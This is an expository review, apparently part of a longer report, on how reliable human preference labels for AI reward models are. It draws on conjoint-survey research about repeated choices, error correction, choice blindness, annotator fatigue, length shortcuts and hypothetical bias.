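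Survey methods also need some adapting for annotation. A survey ends when the questions run out, but annotators often continue until they choose to stop. Survey researchers want to estimate what share of a population holds an opinion, while developers want to predict labels for new items. So developers don't need a representative sample on each item, as long as the annotators across the whole dataset represent the relevant population.

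### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about the problems that market researchers have studied most:

| | Noisy reading of a stable preference | Preference built while answering | Trustworthy if it has consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | People contradict themselves mostly on close calls, and averaging removes the errors | Answers can be steady in one format and reverse in another; non-attitudes stay random | Answers are steadier when something depends on them |
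| Tiredness | Scale falls, but the ratios between part-worths hold | People switch to simpler rules, so the ratios change | Effort drops soonest when nothing is at stake |
| Consequences | Less noise, same ranking | More effort, but format effects can remain | Answers move in a direction that the incentives predict |
| Presentation | Equivalent versions give the same preferences | Attributes gain or lose weight with wording and layout | Matters if it changes what people think will happen or what it will cost them |
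| Adaptive questions | Well-chosen questions give more information per answer | Earlier questions help to shape later preferences | People who notice the pattern may answer so as to steer it |

Comparing choices made by fresh and tired respondents is a fairly clean way to tell noise from construction. If tiredness only adds noise, the better battery in the phone example will still be worth $160. If tired respondents have started to choose mainly on price, the battery's part-worth will fall much further than the price's, and its dollar value will drop. A developer could run the same test on preference labels with two other attributes, such as accuracy and length, if the response pairs varied them independently.

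## Whether the same person chooses the same way twice

When a survey asks someone to choose between the same two phones at the start and again at the end, they have learned nothing about the phones in between, so a changed answer must have some other cause. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, used such repeated questions to measure how reliable forced choices are. They reran eight published political science surveys, on subjects such as political candidates, immigration and housing developments, with new American respondents. Each of 3,289 people took two of the surveys. In each survey, they made five choices between two profiles, such as two candidates, and then answered the first question again with the left and right columns switched.

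People picked the same profile both times in 77% of cases on average, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across surveys. Random choices would match half the time. Inattention doesn't easily explain the changed answers, because Clayton and colleagues had already dropped everyone who failed an attention check. None of the 9,472 respondents in the whole project reported seeing a repeated question.

In a separate survey, respondents answered the same questions again after about a week. They repeated 79.5% of their choices between candidates, compared with 86.7% to 97.4% of their answers to ordinary questions about party and policy. Clayton and colleagues suspect that the candidate choices were less consistent because they involve trade-offs. A candidate profile mixes positions a respondent likes with positions they dislike, while an ordinary survey question covers one position at a time.

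The average effects were much steadier than individual choices. Clayton and colleagues recalculated all 170 AMCEs from the eight surveys, and in the median survey their estimates correlated at 0.9 with the published ones. This is good evidence that the original studies got the order of the effects right, but weaker evidence about their size, since equally noisy answers would shrink the effects in both versions.

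### From agreement to an error rate

To work out how much the effects shrink, Clayton and colleagues assume that each respondent really does prefer one of the two profiles and reports the other by mistake with probability *t*. Two answers to the same question then match if both are right or both are wrong:

$$m = (1-t)^2 + t^2$$

The repeated question measures the match rate *m*. Solving for *t* gives

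$$t = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2m - 1}}{2}$$

If 68% of repeated answers match, the square root is 0.6 and the error rate *t* is 0.20. The error rate is lower than the 32% mismatch rate because either of the two answers can be the mistaken one. The eight surveys' average match rate of 77% implies that about 13% of answers were mistakes.

Mistakes pull a reported share toward 50%. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer phone A, and each person has a 20% chance of reporting the wrong phone. On average, 56 of the 70 report A and 14 report B. Among the 30 who prefer B, 6 report A. The survey therefore shows 62% for A. To undo this, the analyst subtracts *t* and divides by 1 − 2*t*:

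$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - t}{1 - 2t} = \frac{0.62 - 0.20}{0.60} = 0.70$$

Effects on choice shrink by the same factor, so an observed AMCE of 12 percentage points becomes 20 after correction. The correction divides every effect by the same number, so the order of the attributes doesn't change.

Comparisons between groups are less safe, because groups can err at different rates. Suppose an attribute raises the chance of choice by 20 points for young and old people alike, but the young err 25% of the time and the old 10%. The survey will show effects of 10 and 16 points, so older people will seem to care more about the attribute. In the eight replications, the correction widened about 82% of the differences between groups, narrowed 12% and reversed 5%. One published survey had found Republicans more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners,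 but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

None of this proves that the 20% were mistakes. A random utility modeller could describe the phone data by saying that 70% of people choose A four times out of five and the rest choose it one time out of five. That gives the same 62% share for A and the same 68% match rate. An analyst would use 62% to forecast another survey with the same distractions, and 70% to estimate how many people lean toward A.

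### Errors that a repeated question can miss

The correction works if a person's two errors are independent, if everyone errs about equally often, and if people who prefer A are as likely to err as people who prefer B. The table shows what happens otherwise. In each row, 70% of the people who have a preference prefer A, and only the pattern of errors differs.

| Pattern of errors | Share the survey shows | Answers that match on repeat | Share after correction |
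|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone errs 20% of the time | 62% | 68% | 70% |
| Half never err, half toss a coin | 60% | 75% | 64% |
| People who prefer A err 30% of the time, the others 10% | 52% | 65% | 54% |
| Three in ten of those who prefer A misread the question, the same way each time | 49% | 100% | 49% |

Surveying more people won't correct these shares. If a million people each err 20% of the time, the measured share will be very close to 62%. The right option still wins, and in that sense random error averages out. A shared misreading is a systematic error, which can make the wrong option win. Repeating the question won't reveal this error, because people will repeat the misreading too.

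Switching the columns when a question is repeated exposes respondents who always pick the left-hand profile. They contradict themselves every time the columns switch, but would look perfectly reliable if the columns stayed in place.

In Converse's model of non-attitudes, some people hold firm opinions and others answer at random. A single error rate corrects too little for this mixture. Clayton and colleagues found that some people are more reliable than others. They sorted respondents by personal characteristics in two separate samples, and the types that were unreliable in one were mostly unreliable in the other (a correlation of 0.85). Younger, male and non-white respondents were often less consistent. Clayton and colleagues therefore advise estimating *t* separately for each group being compared. This helps, but each estimate still averages over very different people within a group.

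They found no comparable pattern in the options. In an experiment with 48 pairings of news articles, the pairings that one sample judged less reliably were not clearly the same ones that the next sample did (the correlation was 0.23, which could be chance). This is a little surprising because a random utility model predicts more reversals on close pairs. Perhaps people disagree about which pairs are close, in which case averaging over respondents would hide the pattern.

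### Repeated comparisons of AI responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small version of the same test on preference labels. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model had written one answer with access to stored facts about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68.0%).

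People repeated their stronger preferences more often. When they had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". A random utility model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few pairs, a gap of 15 points could also be due to chance.

At 68% agreement, the formula puts the error rate at 20%, but the data are too limited to conclude that one preference label in five is wrong. Allowing only for sampling error, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%, so correcting an observed share of 62% could give anything from 66% to 82%. The real uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied all the repeats. The researchers had also picked pairs in which the two answers differed substantially, so agreement on ordinary pairs might be lower.

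On the other hand, participants could say that the two responses were about the same, so some of the 24 mismatches may be preferences that became ties rather than reversals. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), in 63% of the disagreements between annotators, one chose a tie and the other chose a response. If the same proportion held here, only about 9 of the 24 mismatches would be reversals, and the error rate among decisive answers would be about 8%.

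*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* keeps only the "much better" pairs for its reward model, which then predicts 72.8% of held-out labels. The paper describes this as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%, but the model has more room to improve than that comparison suggests, because a retest compares one noisy answer with another. A model that always predicted each person's settled preference would disagree with a label only when the label was wrong, and by the formula above it would match about 85% of the labels.

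A similar problem affects ceilings based on agreement between people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. One expert agreed with another 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats this as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. A model that always picked the majority's choice would match every expert on those pairs and two out of three on the rest, or about 86% of individual judgments.

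Some judgments are much easier to repeat. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses for form and meaning on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This standard is lenient, because two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, but random raters would not meet it on every pair.

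### Repeated ratings, and dropping inconsistent annotators

The larger studies of annotator consistency use ratings instead of choices. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains conversations between language models and 1,396 people, who scored replies from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for cases where a person had given the same model's identical reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points.

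They sorted the cases by hand into the four types described earlier and counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby, at 89 and then at 15.

These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases for their inconsistency, so a developer can't use the 57% they call non-attitudes to estimate what share of all labels reflect no real preference. That estimate would also require the number of identical repeats that got similar scores.

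Their broader counts depend heavily on what qualifies as the same item. Of 683 nearly identical pairs, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, the figure was 55% of 43,933 pairs. The larger set probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which a careful annotator should score differently.

A person's scores can also change without their choices changing. Someone who scores two replies 80 and 60 on Monday and 65 and 45 on Tuesday has lowered both by 15 points but still prefers the first. The formula for *t* therefore can't convert these changes in scores into an error rate for preference labels.

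The evidence on filtering comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Americans rated how harmful users' prompts were, without seeing a model's responses. No one rated an identical prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for reworded prompts and also devised a measure of inconsistency that needs no repeats. For each person and each theme, such as privacy, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within that theme by the variance expected from a random set of their ratings. A high ratio means that the person's ratings within the theme are widely spread.

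A wide spread of ratings can be reasonable. Someone may think it harmless to ask where a chief executive went to college but serious to ask for schoolchildren's personal details. Their privacy ratings will be widely spread, yet they might give exactly the same ratings a year later. The measure allows for people who rate everything near 100 by comparing them with their own usual spread, but it still doesn't distinguish unstable judgments from consistent ones that vary with the case.

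This matters for the 18.6% of majority verdicts that flipped after filtering. To get verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some prompts must be so close to the threshold that almost any change of panel could change their verdict. A useful comparison would be the number of flips after dropping half the annotators at random.

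The less consistent half of the raters were also more lenient, so a developer who drops them may remove a more permissive view of harm along with the noise. *PluriHarms* found that models that took account of who was rating predicted the ratings significantly better than models that predicted a consensus, so at least part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

### Swapped choices that annotators did not notice

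In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked the person to justify the choice in writing. On four trials per person, Wu secretly swapped in the rejected response, under a heading saying that the person had selected it.

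Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps. Some of Wu's participants defended the substitute by praising features their own choice lacked, such as a list of steps.

An unnoticed swap doesn't prove that the participant had no preference, or show that they would choose differently on a second try. The swap happens after the choice, and to catch it, a participant has to remember the selected text, compare it with the text on the page, and be willing to tell the researcher that something is wrong. A participant who would pick the same response every time could miss the swap by skimming, and noticing every swap wouldn't guarantee the same choice next week. Wu lists the stability of repeated choices as a question for future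 work.

The justifications even suggest that many choices had lasting reasons behind them:

| What the justification fitted | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substitute on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% |
| None, because the person reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

In about a third of the swaps, people explained their original choice while looking at the response they hadn't chosen. (AI raters sorted the explanations, and Wu checked the results.) Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so not objecting didn't always mean failing to notice.

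The experiment casts more doubt on a common form of quality control, in which a developer asks annotators to explain their labels and accepts the labels if the explanations sound sensible. A developer doing this would have accepted most of the swapped labels. The experiment also does not show whether the swap changes people's minds. Wu cites research in which the choice people believed they had made influenced their later choices between faces. Showing annotators both swapped and unswapped pairs again a week later would test this for AI responses.

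### Reversed labels in reward-model training

Wu also measured how much damage wrong labels do. Starting from the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels, trained reward models on the result and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs. The smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, gave these results:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy on test pairs |
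|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halves when 16% of labels are reversed, or 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters. Random error should have roughly this effect. If annotators would split 90 to 10 on a pair, reversing 16% of the labels makes the split 77 to 23, and the matching gap in Bradley–Terry scores falls from 2.2 to 1.2. The preferred response still scores higher, which is all that accuracy measures, so a developer who tracks only accuracy will hardly notice the change.

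The original labels contained errors as well. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of comparisons, and Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were already noise. If all the disagreement came from random error, equally common on both sides, each side's error rate would be about 25%, but some of the disagreement presumably reflected differences in taste.

When 50% of the labels are reversed, they contain no information, and the reward model tended to give longer responses higher scores. Wu then had another language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. Judged by the model trained on the original labels, the model trained on 50% reversed labels picked no better than chance. But the scores it gave the winning answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer relying on those scores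 would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

The effect of wrong labels depends on which ones are wrong as well as how many. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps or the 30% with the narrowest. Most of the signal survived when the wide-gap pairs were reversed, but reversing the narrow-gap pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model's choices differed from its original version's on 23% of test pairs after the wide-gap reversal and on 40% after the narrow-gap reversal.

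Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most of what a reward model learns. Correct labels on obvious pairs soon have little effect because the model already predicts them. Labels on close pairs keep adjusting the scores, in the wrong direction if the labels are reversed. This explanation must be incomplete, because a reversed label on an obvious pair is even further from the model's prediction and should shift the scores more. Perhaps obvious pairs differ in ways that many other labels also cover, so the correct labels outweigh the reversed ones.

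The test is also harsher than ordinary inconsistency would be, because Wu reversed all of the closest pairs. An annotator who tossed a coin would reverse only about half of them, and participants in the memory study reversed fewer than half of their slight preferences. Reversing all of the closest pairs simulates a systematic error, as if annotators always favoured the more confident answer when they couldn't tell which was right.

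A developer has to show annotators some pairs twice to learn how many of its labels are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. If an annotator's true rate of making the same choice twice is 77%, the estimate from those 100 repeats will usually fall within 8 points of it. Their minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is too few to judge individuals. With 20, the same annotator could easily score anywhere from 59% to 95%, and someone choosing at random could reach 70%.

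## Whether answers get worse as the questions go on

Over a long series of choices, people may learn, tire or start to satisfice. As they learn, they get used to the format and work out what they want, so their choices become more consistent. Fatigue, which here includes boredom, leads to more mistakes. People who satisfice fall back on a shortcut, such as picking the cheaper phone or the one on the left. Tired people have more reason to satisfice, but some people do it from the first question.

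These processes produce different patterns in the data. The table uses the earlier phone example, in which the phone with the better battery costs $100 more. It shows how people might be choosing by the end of a survey that puts each phone on the left or right at random.

| By the last questions | Share choosing the better phone | Share choosing the left phone | Battery's dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|
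| Nothing has changed | 57% | 50% | $160 |
| Scale has halved because people make more mistakes | 54% | 50% | $160 |
| People give the battery half as much weight | 48% | 50% | $80 |
| Half the people always pick the left phone | 54% | 75% | $160 |

When scale halves, the company needs about four times as many answers to measure the battery's part-worth with the same relative precision. If people start to neglect the battery, more answers won't correct its dollar value. The left-hand habit produces the same 54% as the halved scale, so an analyst who never checks which side people pick will mistake it for random error. Learning would usually raise scale, and if it happens alongside fatigue, the two can cancel out in the averages.

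### Thirty questions about candidates

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, tested how much information people can handle in one conjoint question. In a companion study, they tested how many questions people can answer. They recruited 4,921 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each $1.25. Everyone chose between two hypothetical presidential candidates 30 times, several times more than in a typical political survey. Each table listed between 4 and 20 attributes, always including education and party. The effects below are AMCEs in percentage points, each with a standard error of about one point:

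| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Effect of party | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| Variation in choices explained by the two | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came between the first question and the second, which is too early for tiredness to explain it. People may have read the first table more carefully than the rest. Or they may have relied on education and party at first and then begun to notice the other attributes, which would also reduce the share of variation that these two explain.

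Over the next 28 questions, the effect of education fell by 8% and that of party by 2%, and both declines are small enough to be chance. If the only change was that some people gave up and guessed, between 2% and 8% of them had started guessing by the end. People also did not narrow their attention to party, since education had 64% of party's effect at question 2 and 60% at question 30. A sample of 1,613 people from another survey company, whose members take fewer surveys, showed the same stability. The researchers concluded that survey designers should choose a length of up to 30 questions based on cost and statistical precision, but warned that people might tire sooner when the subject is unfamiliar.

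For the test of attributes, Bansak and colleagues ran a preliminary survey to find extra facts that people didn't associate with the main attributes and so wouldn't use to guess them, such as a candidate's famous relative. They then gave people up to 35 of these facts alongside four main attributes. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the effect of sharing the candidate's party fell from 19.8 points with no extra facts to 14.7 at its lowest.

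A second experiment used hotel rooms and added facts that people might care about, such as pillow material. With 18 of these facts, the effect of an ocean view fell from 17.5 points to 8.2, and the effect of paid internet access fell from 30.3 to 13.1. The main attributes kept roughly the same relative importance.

Bansak and colleagues attribute these declines to satisficing, but careful choices could explain part of them in the hotel experiment. Someone who cares about pillows will sometimes pick the room with better pillows over the one with an ocean view. That choice lowers the effect of the view even if the person weighs every fact, just as a wider range of prices lowers the AMCE of the battery.

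### Why the early warnings were stronger

Researchers who worry about long surveys often cite Bradley and Daly (1994), who found that scale fell significantly over a transport survey averaging 13 choices per person. To test whether this result was general, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, estimated a separate scale for each question in five transport surveys from four countries, with 8 to 16 questions per person. They found no consistent decline in any of them. In one sample of Atlanta drivers, scale rose by 23% between the first question and the eighth.

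In one sample, of Danes who weren't commuting, scale did seem to fall by 65% from the first question to the second. Hess and colleagues traced this to a habit of picking the left-hand option, which was so strong at the first question that travel time had no detectable effect on people's choices. That habit made the first answers easy to predict, so they looked precise.

Hess and colleagues also found that allowing scale to vary barely changed the monetary values. For the Danish non-commuters, the value of an hour's travel went from 33.6 to 32.7 kroner. This is a weak test, because scale cancels out of monetary values. In a stricter test, they fitted separate part-worths to each question, which improved the fit in all but one sample. Most of the changes had no clear direction, but the values that did drift rose more often than they fell. They suggest this may reflect learning, with people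 starting out wary of cost and then getting a better sense of the trade-offs.

Hess and colleagues suggest that Bradley and Daly's design may have bored people. Each respondent compared pairs from a set of nine options drawn for them until their answers implied a complete ranking, so the same options could keep coming back. Hess and colleagues also doubt that most earlier studies had randomised the order of questions. If everyone gets the hard questions last, scale can fall even if no one is tired.

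Whether people answer on paper or online may also matter. Hess and colleagues report that Savage and Waldman (2008) compared postal and online respondents and found that only the online answers got worse. People with a paper questionnaire can put it down and come back later, which may explain the difference. Other studies in their review found that respondents learned over the first six to ten questions and in some cases then grew tired.

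The average can also stay stable while a minority of people change how they choose. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) analysed the answers of 624 people in Ireland who each made 16 choices about paying to save rare fish in a lake. It estimated that about two-thirds had stable preferences and a stable error rate throughout. Most of the others seemed to learn during the early questions and tire during the later ones.

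The people whose preferences changed gave cost far more weight in the first eight questions and the last four than in the questions in between. That looks more like people following a simple rule about cost than like extra random error. But Campbell and colleagues chose the boundaries between early, middle and late by trying several and keeping those that generally fitted best, so the pattern needs testing on new data.

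A conference study, Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024), gave respondents three surveys of 32 choices each, at different levels of complexity. It measured fatigue through self-reports, trap questions and how well a model fitted respondents' choices. It found fatigue, but with limited practical consequences, which agrees with most of the later academic work. There is fairly strong evidence that fatigue does little damage to average results in a survey of about 30 compact questions.

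### Annotation work is longer and heavier

Annotation often involves much more work than a conjoint survey. The table compares the candidate survey with two recent projects, one in which people compared AI-written stories and one in which they labelled tweets.

| | Candidate survey | Story comparisons | Tweet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per person | 30 choices | 60 pairs, with six judgments on each | About 3,560 tweets |
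| Reading per item | 8 to 40 table entries | Two stories, about 1,070 words in all | One tweet |
| Period | One survey | Up to seven days | About ten weeks |
| Pay | $1.25 | $100 | A university's hourly rate |

The 60 story pairs contain about 64,000 words. People in the candidate survey also saw the same attributes in the same order every time, so they could learn where to look, whereas an annotator has to find the differences between two new texts each time. Better pay may encourage more care, but payment per item also rewards speed. Annotators may also do the same job for weeks, which gives them more time to learn it and to get bored with it.

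The tweet project shows that labels can change a good deal over such a period. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students judge the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement fell from 92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 means chance and 100 means perfect agreement. The average number of identical labels in a row also grew, from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students.

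Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot". That is plausible, but the increase is small. Given the dataset's final mix of positive, negative and neutral labels, a perfectly careful annotator who saw the tweets in random order would average runs of about 1.6 tweets. A later batch with fewer positive tweets would also lengthen the runs, even if every annotator kept concentrating.

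Speed was a poor guide to quality. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of the drop came early, while agreement was still high. Practice probably explains some of the drop. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) also found that annotators sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time share a frame of mind. The students may also have conferred, although they were supposed to work independently. The longest gaps came in the last batches, near the end of the semester, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effects of tiredness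 or coursework.

Run lengths would be more informative for preference labels. If a developer randomly places each response on the left or right, a careful annotator's runs of same-side choices will average two, whatever the responses contain. A higher average then indicates a habit of picking the same side.

Current checks are cruder. *SIPO* (2025), which collected preferences between AI-generated images, randomised which image appeared on each side, allowed breaks during the 200 comparisons and discarded annotators who picked the same side almost every time. Someone who chose carefully 160 times and then clicked left for the last 40 would pick the left side about 60% of the time, so they would probably not be discarded.

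### Little direct evidence on preference labels

Published evidence on whether pairwise preference labels get worse during a session is very limited. The closest evidence comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven students picked the better of two stories on five qualities and overall, with no option to call a tie. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, and each student's pace stayed fairly steady. Three students reported fatigue afterwards. One thought it would have changed their answers, and the other two said "maybe".

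A steady pace doesn't prove that a student is paying steady attention, because someone who skims from the beginning also has a steady pace. The fastest student's median implies reading almost 600 words a minute, more than twice an ordinary reading speed, even if the six judgments took no time. The paper keeps this student's answers, partly because the student was an experienced reader with a consistent pace.

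The paper also reports that leaving this student out changed the overall results by less than two points, but this doesn't show whether the student was guessing. Stories by reasoning models, the kind of model the study was testing, won only 55% of the votes, so removing one student who had tossed a coin every time would move the result by about one point. Agreement between students can't reveal guessing either, because it was barely above chance, which the paper attributes mainly to differences in taste.

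*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that the quality of preference labels fell by 0.08 an hour for binary choices and 0.03 an hour for a format with sliders. But the paper doesn't define quality, and each format had only five annotators, so these numbers are not a usable estimate of fatigue. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 68% of repeated choices matched, but the repeats were three days apart, so they can't show what happens between an annotator's first and fourth hour.

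Other researchers suspect that annotators take shortcuts even when fresh. According to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote between two AI answers, some visitors may go by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully. *ResponseRank* (2025) raises the possibility that annotators skim long texts, after finding that response times were a poor indicator of how strongly people preferred an answer.

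*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that existing datasets often include timestamps but usually lack the annotator's time on task, breaks and workload, which makes it hard to tell whether answers get worse as the questions go on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful working conditions shift preferences, perhaps toward responses that offer immediate emotional support, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this. Most public reports of strain concern people who screen harmful content, and it isn't known how often the same people also compare responses.

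### Why a shortcut does more damage than a guess

Suppose tired annotators supply a fifth of the labels in a dataset. They could guess, or they could always pick the longer response. The table shows the share of all labels that go to the shorter response in each case:

| What careful annotators think | Nobody is tired | Tired annotators guess | Tired annotators pick the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
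| 80% prefer the shorter response | 80% | 74% | 64% |
| 60% prefer the shorter response | 60% | 58% | 48% |
| They are evenly split | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Guessing, like other random error, never changes which response wins. The shortcut makes the longer response win the second comparison, even though most careful annotators prefer the shorter one.

Training a language model against these scores can then magnify the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through the ideal case, in which a developer maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. If a bias adds Δ*r* to one response's lead over another, training multiplies the odds of producing it instead of the other by

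$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. In the last row of the table, the shortcut gives the longer of two equally good responses a lead of 0.41. With a penalty strength of 0.1, this makes the longer response about 58 times as likely, relative to the shorter one, as it was before training. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, but it shows how a small lead can matter. Guessing mostly shrinks the gaps between scores, and a developer can roughly compensate for that by weakening the penalty.

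Choosing by position does less harm than choosing by length if the developer randomises the sides. An annotator who always clicks left then picks the longer response about half the time, so their labels are equivalent to random guesses. Without randomisation, the newer model's answer might always appear on the left, and the reward model could then learn to favour whatever is distinctive about that model's writing.

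Length remains a problem even when answers are randomly assigned to sides, because it is a property of the text. It is also a tempting shortcut for judging quality, since longer answers are often better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that about 66% of annotators' above-chance preference for the higher-quality output was associated with length, but cautions that this isn't necessarily bias.

Hiring more annotators won't reduce the bias from a shortcut that tired people share, and it may not add much precision if they work under the same conditions. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the answers within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has measured the real correlation among preference annotators.

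Developers could test for the shortcut by showing the pairs in random order, recording each label's place in the session, and checking whether annotators choose the longer response more often in the last hour than in the first. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 labels from each hour, or more if a few annotators supplied most of them. If the share of longer responses chosen stayed level while annotators repeated their own choices less reliably, developers could conclude that tiredness was adding random error without increasing the preference for length.

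## Whether people choose differently when the choice has consequences

Even a fresh and attentive person may choose a phone in a survey but not buy it in a shop. Many researchers use the term "hypothetical bias" only when people say they would pay more than they really do. Haghani and colleagues define it more broadly, as a deviation in any measure, in either direction, that arises because people answered in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. Their definition is useful because the direction varies. In transport, for example, the value people put on saving travel time tends to be lower in surveys than in data on their real journeys.

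A more realistic setting can still differ from ordinary life. Haghani and colleagues distinguish five degrees of realism, which they illustrate with drivers choosing a route. The least realistic is an online survey, followed by a driving simulator with real tolls, trips that drivers make in their own cars on a researcher's instructions, and GPS records of people who know they are being tracked. The most realistic data come from phone networks, because collecting them doesn't influence anyone's route. In their review, 39 studies compared a survey with the second degree of realism and only 7 with the fifth. So most of the evidence on hypothetical bias compares surveys with experiments that have real stakes, rather than with everyday behaviour.

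### What can go wrong when nothing is at stake

People in a hypothetical survey may overstate what they would pay for a product. They may also weigh its features differently than they would when buying it, for instance by caring less about the price. Or they may think less carefully, so their answers predict their later choices less well. The table applies each possibility to the earlier pair of phones, assuming people would really pay up to $500 for the standard one.

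| How people answer the survey | Most they would pay for the standard phone | Value of the better battery | Share choosing the better phone at $100 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they would with real money | $500 | $160 | 57% |
| Too ready to buy any phone | $605 | $160 | 57% |
| Half as sensitive to price | $1,000 | $320 | 63% |
| More carelessly, so that scale halves | $500 | $160 | 54% |

People who are too ready to buy add the same amount to the utility of every phone, relative to keeping their money, so this amount cancels out of a choice between two phones. An analyst can detect it only if the survey lets people buy nothing. Analysts usually calculate willingness to pay from conjoint data by finding the price at which a product is exactly as attractive as the "none" option. A forced choice between two products therefore avoids the best-known form of hypothetical bias, at least in the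 logit model, but it can still be affected by the other two.

### How much people overstate

People typically overstate values when a choice is hypothetical, but by less than the factor of two or three that economists long believed. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) found 59 studies that reported both hypothetical and real values. They kept the 28 that measured both in money and with the same method, which gave them 83 comparisons. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35. The mean was 2.60, which fits the old belief, but mostly because the ten largest ratios averaged 10.3. The other 73 averaged 1.54.

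Murphy and colleagues also found that the ratio grows with the amount people state. Their simplest equation predicts that people who say $7.18 will actually pay $3.89, and that people who say $26.55 will pay $10.24, for ratios of about 1.8 and 2.6. The paper also describes the ratio as essentially one at $10, but the same equation gives about two. Some of this growth comes from the calculation itself, because the stated amount is the numerator of the ratio, so a study that gets a high stated amount by chance gets a high ratio too.

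A later meta-analysis, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), covers only private goods, meaning things people buy for themselves. Across 115 comparisons from 77 studies, people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, though in 16 of the comparisons they understated it. Schmidt and Bijmolt measured how expensive a product was by its real value instead of its stated value, and found that the overstatement grew only slightly with price, by 0.02% for each extra dollar. Chance errors bias this estimate in the opposite direction from one based on stated value, so the true effect of price may lie between the two.

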